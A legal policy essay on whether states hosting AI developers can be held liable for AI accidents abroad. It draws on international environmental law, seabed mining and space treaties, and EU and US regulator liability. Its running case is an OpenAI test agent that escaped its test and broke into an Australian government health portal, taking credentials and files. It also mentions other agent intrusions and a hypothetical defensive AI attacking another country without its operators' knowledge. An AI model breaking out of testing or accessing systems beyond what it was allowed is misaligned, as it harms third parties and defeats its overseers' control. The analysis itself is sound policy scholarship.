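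Vigilance is difficult without access to the operator's records. In an article summarised in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026), Cedric Pfeiler applies *Pulp Mills* to autonomous ships. The state whose flag a ship flies must exercise effective control over it, but the ship's operating data may be on servers in another country, and a private contract can't override that country's data laws. Pfeiler therefore argues that flag states need agreements with the states that have authority over the servers. Host states would need similar agreements if a Californian developer trained a model in a data centre abroad and the logs stayed there.

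### The Commission's rules on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) give the fullest account of the duty. Under these articles, the state where a hazardous activity takes place should authorise it in advance, assess the risk, and notify and consult the countries that might be harmed. Those countries can take part in managing the risk but cannot veto the activity. A state that neglects these steps may incur state responsibility even though the activity remains lawful.

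If this regime applied to frontier AI, the United States would struggle to justify not requiring OpenAI to obtain a licence before running its model in June. But Article 1 limits the articles to activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". According to the Commission's commentary, the harm must result from a physical quality of the activity itself, which excludes, for example, the damage one country's monetary policy does to another's economy.

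Copying files from a statistics portal is almost certainly not covered. A lawyer could argue that any change to a server is physical, but by that reasoning the arrival of an email would be physical too. An agent that opened the gates of a dam would be a harder case, because the flood would be physical but its cause would have crossed the border as information, unlike the smelter's fumes. A court that wanted to include such a case probably could, because the Commission deliberately chose not to list the covered activities, expecting that technology would soon make any list out of date.

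The harm must also be "significant", which the commentary defines as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Australia's deputy prime minister called the June breach "relatively minor", which would make it harder for the country's lawyers to argue that the harm met this threshold. However, the articles deal with risk, so what the agent could have done matters as well as what it did.

The articles also partly resolve the dispute over which country is the host. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) treats territory as the dominant basis for jurisdiction, so the state where the activity takes place takes precedence over states with other claims. For AI, this favours the country with the data centre if the activity is the computation, but the country with the company's head office if the activity is deciding what to run and with which safeguards. Where several states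 have jurisdiction, each must comply with the articles, and they should act jointly where appropriate.

States have never turned the articles into a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no such treaty in 2015, and the General Assembly has not adopted one since. Courts can apply the parts that reflect customary international law, but the articles cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences, which excludes most AI accidents.

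A disaster can happen even when the host state has been diligent, and the International Law Commission dealt with this case separately. Its *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) aim to get victims prompt and adequate compensation even when nobody has breached a duty. The operator normally pays first, without proof of fault, although the law may cap what it owes. The host state should make sure that the operator has insurance or other financial security. If that is not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available, and Principle 7 encourages treaties that set up industry or state funds for this purpose.

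The principles come close to a developer-first system with a public backstop, but they give Australia no claim. The Commission made them non-binding and left open what share the state should bear. It also acknowledged that states had accepted liability themselves essentially only for activities in outer space. The principles also have the same physical limit as the prevention articles.

### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

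In July 2025 the ICJ gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they state the Court's view of existing law. Private companies emit much of the world's greenhouse gas, so the Court had to explain how a state could be responsible for those emissions. It answered that the wrongful act is the state's failure to meet its obligations, not the emission itself. A state may therefore be responsible if it does not take the legislative and regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The Court said that licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, for example, could be wrongful, and it described the standard of due diligence as stringent.

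Much of this reasoning would apply to AI developers as well as emitters. A failure to regulate OpenAI would be the United States' own omission, so Australia wouldn't need to show that the company acted for the government. Causation would be easier to prove in one respect, because OpenAI's logs connect the June intrusion to a single model run by a single company, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to one country's power stations.

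It is much less clear that states are obliged to regulate AI. The Court was applying a customary duty to protect the environment, along with several climate treaties. No comparable treaty obliges the United States to control its developers. The climate standard is stringent partly because governments have for decades received and formally approved scientific reports on the effects of emissions. American officials knew far less in June about agents escaping their tests. A court might well read the opinion as confirming that private harm can put a state in breach, and still find that the state had no relevant duty.

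### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have this duty, at least for the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. They start from the precautionary principle. In its best-known version, from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. On this view, expert disagreement about whether AI threatens human survival doesn't excuse governments from acting.

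Druzin and colleagues then have to show that precaution applies to AI as well as the environment, and that it obliges states to act rather than only permitting them to. On the first point, they point out that states also apply precaution to food safety, chemicals and public health, and that the Rio Declaration itself put human beings at the centre. On the second, they rely heavily on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In a 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, where a treaty already made states supervise the companies they sponsor, its judges treated precaution as part of due diligence and held that a state has to act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the evidence is incomplete.

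Neither step is secure, and the article acknowledges much of the contrary authority. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general law. Some scholars think it applies only to the environment. On a weaker reading, governments can use the principle only to defend rules they have chosen to adopt, for instance when a trading partner complains. That would help Australia defend its planned AI rules, but would not oblige the United States to have any. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe. In *Pulp Mills*, however, the ICJ said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

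Critics of AI regulation object that precaution sacrifices large, certain benefits to avoid speculative risks. Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, not weighing that safety against every benefit given up. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair answer for extinction risks, but it doesn't help much with an agent that copies files from a health portal. A state could take every precaution against extinction and still let such intrusions continue.

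The other branch of the argument rests on the right to life, which binds almost every state by treaty and, according to Druzin and colleagues, all states by custom. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but it requires states to protect people from them. For dangerous activities, the European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision, and to make operators take practical precautions. The threat doesn't have to come from a human being, so an AI system that nobody controls would count. Druzin and colleagues add that a state may be responsible when a threat that begins on its territory harms people elsewhere, citing the UN Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

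This branch has a better-developed standard of care than the precautionary principle does, but foreseeability is its weakness. In cases about protecting particular people, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to life. The Human Rights Committee uses a looser test of reasonably foreseeable threats, and Druzin and colleagues point to its 2022 decision in *Billy v. Australia*, which considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the majority rejected the Torres Strait Islanders' right-to-life claim because it thought Australia still had time to act, and upheld only their claims about home life and culture. If sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead was too remote, a claim based on a disputed probability of extinction would be difficult to make.

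Human rights treaties are also hard to apply to harm that crosses borders. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear claims by young people in Portugal against more than 30 other governments over the effects of their emissions. The United States has joined neither the European nor the American human rights convention. It has ratified the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, but maintains that the covenant protects only people within its territory. In any case, the June breach endangered no one's life.

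Even if Druzin and colleagues are right that governments must regulate, they leave open what form the regulation should take, and a claimant needs to name the precaution that was missing. A court could judge an aviation regulator against detailed international standards, but for AI it would have to choose among voluntary codes, company policies and a few new statutes.

### Do states accept the duty online?

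Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* suggests that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The qualifier is justified because states disagree about whether due diligence is a binding obligation in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regard it as one. Britain, New Zealand and Israel have said that states have not yet done enough to establish such a rule. The United States stated in 2021 that it had not found the practice or legal conviction needed to establish a general duty of due diligence, in cyberspace or elsewhere.

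The sceptics have good evidence from 2015, when a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but listed this as a voluntary norm. Britain argues that states would not have called the rule non-binding if they thought it already bound them. Supporters answer that the *Corfu Channel* duty applies to all uses of territory, so they don't need to prove a separate rule for computers. That is the more natural reading, because the Court stated the duty in general terms. But custom depends on what states accept, and the state likely to be the defendant does not accept this rule.

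Winning that argument would not be enough for Australia. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber law by independent experts, includes the duty but limits it to operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state and that the host state knew about or should have known about. Most of the experts rejected any general obligation to take preventive measures. Australia's own published position is similarly that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to stop it.

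No public account suggests that any American official knew about the June intrusion while it was happening, and OpenAI did not find out until August. Neither version of the duty would therefore cover Australia's case. The Commission's prevention articles call for supervision in advance but cover only physical harm. The cyber version covers harm to data, but it mostly begins when the state learns of the harm, and by then this intrusion was over.

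### Accidental intrusions and sovereignty

Australia could also say that the intrusion violated its sovereignty, its exclusive right to govern its own territory. The Netherlands considers respect for sovereignty an obligation in its own right, though it acknowledges that some countries disagree. Ireland adds that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty by interfering with data, even if nothing physical breaks. Britain does not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, attributes the disagreement to states' interests, because a strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also restricts its own operations abroad.

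Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses accidental intrusions, including the Australian breach, in *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). She assumes that the obligation exists and, following the *Tallinn Manual*, says it can be violated by infringing a state's territorial integrity or by interfering with functions that only a government performs. The June breach doesn't fit either ground well. The agent wrote files to a server but is not known to have disabled anything, and Services Australia could still publish its statistics. Australia would have a better case under Ireland's approach, because the agent took credentials and internal files.

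Van Benthem is mainly concerned with a case that has not happened yet, in which a government uses AI to defend its networks and the system mounts an operation against another country without its operators' knowledge. She asks whether the rules that protect sovereignty require intent. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of fault, so the answer depends on the particular rule. Intent would also be very hard to prove. internationallaw.blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) observes that even the developers and operators of such a system may not understand why it acted as it did. If the rule requires intent, a state could deploy an unpredictable AI system and owe nothing for what it did, but without that requirement a state could be in breach because of a malfunction that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

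But this would not affect a claim over June, because the obligation to respect sovereignty binds states, and OpenAI's intrusion is not attributable to the United States. Ireland's statement explicitly requires the operation to be "attributable to another state".

### If Australia brought a claim

Australia's best case would be that the United States failed to supervise a company it knew to be running dangerous experiments. Australia would have to name a precaution that a careful government would have required, such as isolating test models from the internet or monitoring them continuously, but it did not require these of developers either. *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Edison, 2026) reports that the country still has not settled how much knowledge or negligence would make a company criminally liable under its planned law. Australia does require firms to disclose intrusions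 within 72 hours, according to *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (TimesLIVE, 2026). A similar American rule for developers would have reduced some of the delay but would not have prevented the breach.

The argument that a state could have foreseen this kind of harm was weak in June and is much stronger now. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring, but this only became public in September. By then the Hugging Face intrusion was well known, and Anthropic had reported four incidents with an early version of its Claude model. OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about its models' behaviour, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. A government that let the same thing happen in 2027 would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

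Australia would then have to show that proper supervision would have made a difference. In the 2007 genocide case, the ICJ found that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, but it awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have prevented the massacre. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the activity. That helps Australia's case, because it suggests that a rule requiring such monitoring could have stopped the intrusion or at least shortened it.

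Finding a court would be harder still. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent. Australia has generally accepted the court's jurisdiction, with exceptions, but the United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case. An Australian court would normally have to dismiss a claim against the United States because of state immunity. The United States could agree to arbitration, as Canada did over the smelter, but relations over technology are already poor. TimesLIVE describes American anger at Australia's social media ban for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news. The Commission's prevention articles would let either side demand an impartial fact-finding commission, which might obtain OpenAI's logs, but the articles do not bind the United States.

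Without a court to hear its claim, Australia could take countermeasures, which means withholding something it owes the United States. These would have to be proportionate to the injury, and they would be unlawful if the United States had not breached an obligation. A negotiated payment is more plausible. In 1955 the United States, without accepting legal liability, paid Japan $2 million for the effects of a nuclear test that had covered a fishing boat in fallout.

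Even if Australia won a judgment, the award would be modest. The nearest guide is a 2018 decision in which the ICJ ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 for damage to a wetland and related expenses. Costa Rica had claimed around $6.7 million. The Court allowed some of the cost of inspecting and monitoring the site, but not the regular salaries Costa Rica would have paid its officials anyway. On the same basis, Australia could hope to recover the cost of outside forensic work, but not most of its staff time. If the agent had broken into a private hospital instead, Australia would be claiming on the hospital's behalf, and the hospital would generally have to try the American courts first.

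Australia could seek the same costs from OpenAI without proving anything about how the US government behaved. But only the United States could give Australia a commitment to supervise developers in future. International courts can order such assurances where the circumstances call for them, and a binding promise of isolated tests and prompt notice would be worth more to Australia than recovering its repair costs.

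## Could a state be made liable for failing to regulate its developers?

If Australia brought a claim against the United States, its main problem would be that no agreed text lists what a government must require of its AI developers. A treaty could list those duties and make a state pay for the damage when it neglects one. A national statute could do the same for claims in that country's own courts. Governments have already accepted such a rule for deep-seabed mining, and courts in Europe and the United States have long had to decide when a careless regulator must pay.

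### How the rule works for seabed mining

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can explore or mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, the intergovernmental body that oversees the area, and is sponsored by a state that has joined the convention. Nauru, a Pacific country of roughly 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company but feared that one serious accident could cost more than it could pay. At Nauru's prompting, the Authority's council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a sponsor might owe. The chamber answered in a unanimous advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

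A sponsoring state has a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor obeys the convention, the Authority's rules and the contract. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence, so a state that makes its best efforts isn't automatically in breach when the contractor breaks a rule. The state must take more care over riskier activities, so it must do more for mining than for prospecting. It also has to keep its measures under review, because measures that were once good enough can become inadequate as knowledge improves.

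The Chamber said the state must have laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for making the contractor comply, and that these may include active supervision. A private agreement between the state and the contractor is not enough, partly because outsiders may be unable to read it or hold the state to it. By this standard, the American AI companies' voluntary accord would not count as regulation.

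The sponsoring state also has direct duties, whatever the contractor does. It must apply a precautionary approach, help the Authority supervise mining, and make sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation in its courts. If the contractor has not shown that it could carry out an emergency order, the state must either make sure the contractor provides a guarantee or help the Authority act. A state that breaches a direct duty cannot defend itself by showing that its laws are otherwise adequate.

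The Chamber rejected some governments' argument that sponsoring states should be strictly liable. A sponsoring state pays only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage, and the claimant has to prove the causal link. The contractor's liability is separate. If the contractor pays for all the damage, the state owes nothing.

If a seabed mining company has the nationality of one state but another state controls it, both must sponsor it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that co-sponsors are jointly and severally liable unless the International Seabed Authority's rules provide otherwise, so a victim can claim the full amount from either state. An AI treaty could treat the country of the head office and the country of the data centre in the same way, so that victims would not have to wait while the two argued over which was the host.

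The Chamber also refused to give developing countries a lower general standard of liability, although the precautionary duty varies with a state's capabilities. It feared that companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were loosest, turning those countries into sponsoring states "of convenience". Because a training run is easier to move than a mine, AI developers could also set up in the states with the loosest rules.

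### The damage nobody has to pay for

Suppose an AI treaty copied these rules, and a developer with $20 billion caused $100 billion of harm.

| What the host state did | Developer pays | Host state pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met all its duties | $20bn | $0 | $80bn |
| Failed, and the failure caused the harm | $20bn | $80bn | $0 |
| Failed, but the harm would have happened anyway | $20bn | $0 | $80bn |

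The victims' losses are the same in every row, but whether anyone compensates them in full depends on how a government behaved before the accident. Several states asked the Chamber to recognize residual liability, under which the sponsoring state would pay whatever the contractor could not. The Chamber found no basis for that in the convention or in customary law. It suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund, and the Authority's draft rules for commercial mining have since included a compensation fund for environmental damage.

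No tribunal has yet ordered a sponsoring state to pay, so nobody knows how well the system would work after a disaster. The system also depends on companies needing a sponsor. The United States never joined the convention and has its own statute for licensing mining in international waters. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up those licences, and the parent of the company that Nauru sponsors applied for one. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if the United States stayed out, and the problem would be more serious because so many of the leading developers are already there.

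### Careless regulators in the European Union

People can claim damages from an EU member state that breaks EU law. The European Court of Justice established this principle in *Andrea Francovich and Danila Bonifaci and others v Italian Republic* (1991). A 1980 directive required member states to set up institutions that would pay workers' wages if an employer became insolvent, but Italy missed the 1983 deadline. Andrea Francovich won a judgment for about 6 million lire against his employer, an electronics firm in Vicenza, but the bailiff found nothing to seize. The Court held that Italy had to compensate workers for the losses its failure caused, provided that the directive was meant to give them rights and its text made clear what those rights were.

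A claimant has to show more when the government has wide discretion. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), about a German beer-purity law and British restrictions on foreign-owned fishing boats, the European Court of Justice set three conditions:

- the rule was intended to give rights to individuals
- the breach was sufficiently serious
- the breach directly caused the loss

A breach is serious enough if the state "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits on its discretion. Judges consider how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left the state and whether the mistake was excusable. A breach is always serious enough if the state persists in it after a court has ruled against it.

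Claims over poor supervision usually fail on the first condition. In the European Court of Justice's *Paul and Others* (2004), usually called *Peter Paul*, three savers had lost money in a German bank that belonged to no deposit-guarantee scheme. The supervisor had examined the bank in 1991 and 1995 but did not close it until 1997. Because Germany had been late in putting the EU's deposit-guarantee directive into law, a German court awarded each saver €20,000, the minimum the directive guaranteed. That covered about 39,000 of the about 131,000 marks Mr Paul had deposited. The savers sought the rest of their money, arguing that the supervisor had been negligent.

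The Court assumed that the supervision had been defective and still found that depositors had no claim under EU law. The banking directives aimed to protect depositors and obliged authorities to supervise banks, but they did not give depositors a right to good supervision. German law could therefore provide that the supervisor acted only in the public interest, which ruled out claims by individuals. The Court noted that several other countries also protected their supervisors from such claims, reasoning that banking supervision is complex and must balance several interests, including financial stability.

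A hospital harmed by a badly supervised AI system would face the same obstacle. The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but *Peter Paul* shows that a protective aim is not enough. In 2022 the Court ruled that EU law gave no right to damages to a man from the Paris region who blamed air pollution for his illness, although the EU's pollution limits were precise and binding. The hospital's best answer would be that the Court in *Peter Paul* relied partly on the deposit guarantee. Its ruling on the guarantee directive applied only if depositors received the prescribed compensation, and the AI Act has no comparable fund.

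Precise duties can produce a different result. EU law gave national authorities five working days to declare a failing bank's deposits unavailable, a step that triggered payment from the guarantee fund. After a Bulgarian bank collapsed in 2014, a saver, Nikolay Kantarev, sued the central bank over its delay, and in 2018 the Court held that the deadline gave depositors rights. Belgium had limited its supervisors' liability because legislators feared that a regulator answerable for everything would become a "lame duck". The judgment put that limit in doubt, according to *Limitation of liability of the FSMA and NBB under pressure?*, a note by the Belgian law firm Eubelius.

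Another case about the same Bulgarian bank could help victims prove their claims. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that people suing a member state may rely on an EU agency's finding that the state broke EU law, even if the finding was not addressed to them. If an EU body formally found that a national AI regulator had ignored its duties, people harmed by that failure could use the finding in court.

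For the most capable models, however, the defendant would often be the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act. *Brasserie du Pêcheur* applies essentially the same conditions for liability to EU institutions as to member states. So if the Commission ignored clear warnings about a model made by Mistral, a French developer, victims would have to sue the Commission even though France is the host state. If the model were OpenAI's and the claim succeeded, the EU would pay for an American company's accident. That might improve European supervision, but the United States, as the host state, would bear none of the liability.

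### Suing an American regulator

Nobody can sue the US government for damages without its consent. Congress consented in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 to claims for negligence by federal employees where a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. Judges decide these cases without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Act does not permit strict liability.

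Congress kept the government's immunity for discretionary functions, and most claims about regulation must overcome this exception. In 1973 a fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris killed most of the people aboard. The airline and victims' families blamed the federal officials who had certified the aircraft. The government had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of inspecting everything, and the Supreme Court held in *Varig Airlines* (1984) that the exception protected both this policy and the way inspectors carried it out.

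*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows how a claimant can overcome the exception. A two-month-old baby caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that the regulations required, and had approved a batch that did not meet the safety standard. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that the exception applies only if officials had a choice to make and the choice was of a kind that called for a judgment about public policy. When a rule prescribes exactly what an official must do, the official has no choice and the exception does not apply.

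The government's liability would therefore depend heavily on the wording of an AI statute. If Congress told a regulator that it "may inspect developers as appropriate", the government would almost never be liable for a missed inspection. The regulator's informal advice to a developer would probably be protected too, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a case about federal officials' involvement in running a savings bank, that even day-to-day decisions can be discretionary. But if the statute barred the regulator from approving a test before it had received the developer's containment plan, approval without the plan would fall outside the exception. The victim would still have to show that a private person would be liable for similar carelessness.

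Better wording would not be enough to help foreign victims, because the Act excludes claims "arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this exclusion covers every injury suffered abroad, even if an official in the United States made the careless decision. A hospital in Lyon could prove that a federal regulator had ignored a mandatory rule and still lose. Congress would have to lift the exclusion for AI, or a treaty would have to provide another way to claim.

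### A list of duties for AI

An AI treaty could combine a general duty to supervise developers with a few direct duties precise enough for a court to enforce. The table shows five candidate duties and the closest existing law for each.

| Duty of the host state | A precise version | Nearest law today |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Allow no large training run or high-risk test until the developer has filed a containment plan | China reviews many public AI services before launch. The EU requires notice of very large models, but not permission |
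| Inspection | Check safeguards and logs on a fixed schedule | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models on the EU market. Federal testing in the US is voluntary |
| Incident notice | Warn the victim's government within 72 hours of learning of an incident | The EU and California require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities |
| Proof of funds | Issue no licence until the developer shows insurance or collateral for a set sum | Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier AI law requires it |
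| Power to halt | Order a stop within a day if a developer loses control of a model | The Commission can restrict or recall models on the EU market |

Little in the last column would have applied to OpenAI's June test, since the AI Act largely exempts testing before release. California's definition of a reportable incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so copying files from a statistics portal might not qualify. Existing laws also mostly place duties on companies and give powers to regulators. The Commission may recall a dangerous model, but that power does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation if the Commission chooses not to use it.

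A written list would help with foreseeability. Just Security notes that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, but that an AI agent's actions may be unpredictable. Under a treaty, Australia could show that American officials had approved a test without a containment plan, and that a proper plan would have cut the model off from the internet. It would not have to show that the officials could have predicted a break-in at a Medicare portal.

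The treaty would also have to define which models it covers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals use the amount of computation in training, but their thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Some proposals would have states review it every year, and others every few months. Scholefield and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to oversee audits of models, security and company governance, with authority to pause development when the risk is unacceptable. Their proposal would cover inspecting developers and halting development, but not proof of funds.

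States that sponsor seabed mining must also make compensation available through their own courts, and states that host AI developers could promise foreign victims the same. For the hospital in Lyon, a promise that American courts would hear its claim against OpenAI might be worth more than the right to complain about how the United States inspected the company.

### Certifying countries

Someone has to check whether each state carries out its duties. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's rules and regulators met a common minimum standard, and the national regulator would deal with the developers. A UN agency similarly audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Developers could also keep their secrets more easily,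 because foreign inspectors would not need to enter their laboratories.

The main sanction would be lost trade. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. They could also certify only countries that enforce these bans. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with international enforcement, because states would have to coordinate to avoid punishing a violator rather than to punish one. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them, and a small group of states could start before others join.

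Withdrawing a certificate would punish a negligent state but would not compensate its victims. A treaty could, however, let victims use an adverse audit as evidence that the state had failed to regulate properly, much as EU claimants can use an agency's finding. The treaty should not treat a certificate as proof of diligence, because an audit might take place a year before the accident and look only at a sample of the regulator's work.

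The proposal needs a common standard, and three years later there is little sign of one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which AI they cover, only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of the model. Several jurisdictions have rules for only a single sector, such as finance or the courts. An auditor could compare these governments' stated goals but would find it hard to set a single passing standard for them all.

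The trade ban was also more plausible in 2023. So many firms now use American models that a ban on products made with them would affect much of the world's software, including the participating countries' own. A narrower sanction, such as excluding uncertified developers from government contracts, would be weaker, but governments might actually use it.

### Would states simply promise less?

The main objection to this kind of liability is that a state can avoid it by promising very little. American law already gives legislators a reason to write "may" instead of "shall", since a mandatory rule exposes the government to claims. Treaty negotiators would have the same reason to agree only to vague duties, and the states that regulated their developers least might also owe the least compensation.

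Under seabed law, the environmental rules of a state that sponsors mining must be at least as strict as those of the International Seabed Authority, so the state cannot reduce its liability by passing a weak law. This works because an international body sets the minimum. An AI treaty that let each country set its own minimum would mostly reward states that used weak rules to evade liability.

Even with a strong list of duties, a regulator might collect every containment plan on time and never read one. A state that had met each precise duty could still be liable under the general duty of supervision if its overall supervision was plainly out of date or conducted in bad faith. But current science limits what inspectors can achieve. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. An inspector could carry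 out every required test properly and still approve a dangerous model, in which case the state would owe nothing.

Supporters reply that this kind of liability gives governments a financial reason to supervise. That is right in principle, but it depends heavily on how courts treat causation. Suppose a treaty obliges the host state to require the $200 million precaution from the earlier example, which would halve the developer's 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The state doesn't require it, and the accident happens. If p₀ is the risk without the precaution and p₁ the risk with it, the probability that the state's failure caused the accident is

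(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = (1% − 0.5%) / 1% = 50%

A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject the claim. If the precaution would have cut the risk to 0.4%, the probability that the state's failure to require it caused the harm would be 60%, and the state would owe the full $80 billion that the developer could not pay. So under this all-or-nothing rule, a government has no financial reason to require any single precaution that removes half the risk or less, however cheap it is.

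A treaty could instead make the state pay in proportion to the probability that its failure caused the harm. In the first case, it would owe half of the $80 billion. A 1% chance of owing $40 billion is an expected cost of $400 million, which equals the uncompensated harm that the state's neglect adds and is twice the price of the precaution. Real probabilities would be rough estimates, but judges would not have to pretend to know whether a particular precaution would have worked.

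Another option is to make the state prove that its failure to regulate did not cause the harm. The International Court of Justice did this in 2022 for a part of the Congo that Uganda had occupied. Uganda had failed in its duty to prevent abuses there, so it had to show that this failure had not caused a particular injury. An AI regulator has far less control than an occupying army, but it is still better placed than a foreign victim, such as a hospital, to find out what went wrong.

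Making a state liable for failing to regulate its developers also gives its government a reason not to investigate an accident thoroughly, because the findings could become the victims' best evidence. A treaty would therefore need an investigator from outside the host state, with access to both the regulator's files and the developer's logs.

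## How would a state guarantee and a right to be repaid work?

A state that has guaranteed its developers' debts owes the money either way, so it has less reason to avoid an honest investigation. Governments have accepted a similar obligation for rockets and satellites since 1967. If a private company's rocket does damage abroad, the country that launched it pays, and national law often lets its government recover some of the money from the company.

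### The space treaties

When diplomats negotiated the Outer Space Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to allow only governments into space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Under the compromise, Article VI, companies may operate in space, but a government must authorise and continually supervise them, and it bears international responsibility for what they do. This rule removes the attribution problem that would defeat an Australian claim over the Medicare portal. If a SpaceX mission breached the treaty, the United States would be responsible as though NASA had flown it.

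Article VII makes the launching country liable for damage to other countries and their people. It does not mention fault, and the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* calls Article VII's relationship to Article VI unclear. The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972), or Liability Convention, contains the detailed rules.

Under the Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. It must pay even if it was careful, and the treaty sets no maximum. Its only real defence is that the claimant's side contributed to the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. But if a satellite damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. The difference makes sense, because people on the ground took no part in the launch, while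 satellite operators have accepted some risk of collision. An AI treaty could impose strict liability for harm to a hospital, and liability only for fault when one developer's agent damages another developer's systems.

The victim's government presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of finding out who was responsible. It doesn't have to try the launching state's courts first, although a victim may sue there instead. If talks don't settle the claim within a year, either government can demand a three-member claims commission. The commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

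The law professor Ronen Perry (2025), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, objects that the treaty separates whoever caused the harm from whoever suffered it. Under the treaty, the company that launched the rocket owes nothing and the injured person has no right to claim. National law determines whether the company ever pays.

### One claim in half a century

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast, thinly populated area. Canada spent about C$14 million on finding and removing the debris. It claimed about C$6 million, leaving out costs such as salaries that it would have paid anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Perry reports that nobody has invoked the treaty at any other time.

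Canada's claim, like a claim over the Medicare portal, was mostly for investigation and cleanup. But the treaty covers only death, injury, damage to health, and loss of or damage to property. Perry thinks the cleanup costs may have been a purely economic loss, which the treaty excludes, though a lawyer could call them the cost of repairing Canadian land. The settlement didn't resolve the question, so an AI treaty would have to explicitly cover investigation and cleanup costs.

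Canada and the Soviet Union settled such a claim over the satellite Cosmos 954 despite being on opposite sides of the Cold War, though it took three years and Canada received only half of what it asked for. The case provides no evidence about whether a state that pays a claim can get its money back from a private company, because the Soviet state owned the satellite. No government has yet paid a treaty claim for a private company's accident and then tried to collect from the company.

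### How governments recover the money

Britain requires licensed spaceflight operators to indemnify the government against claims arising from their flights. According to European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight*, the Space Industry Act 2018 allowed but did not require a licence to cap this indemnity. The *Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025* has made a cap compulsory since 18 February 2026. Britain's own liability to other countries remains unlimited.

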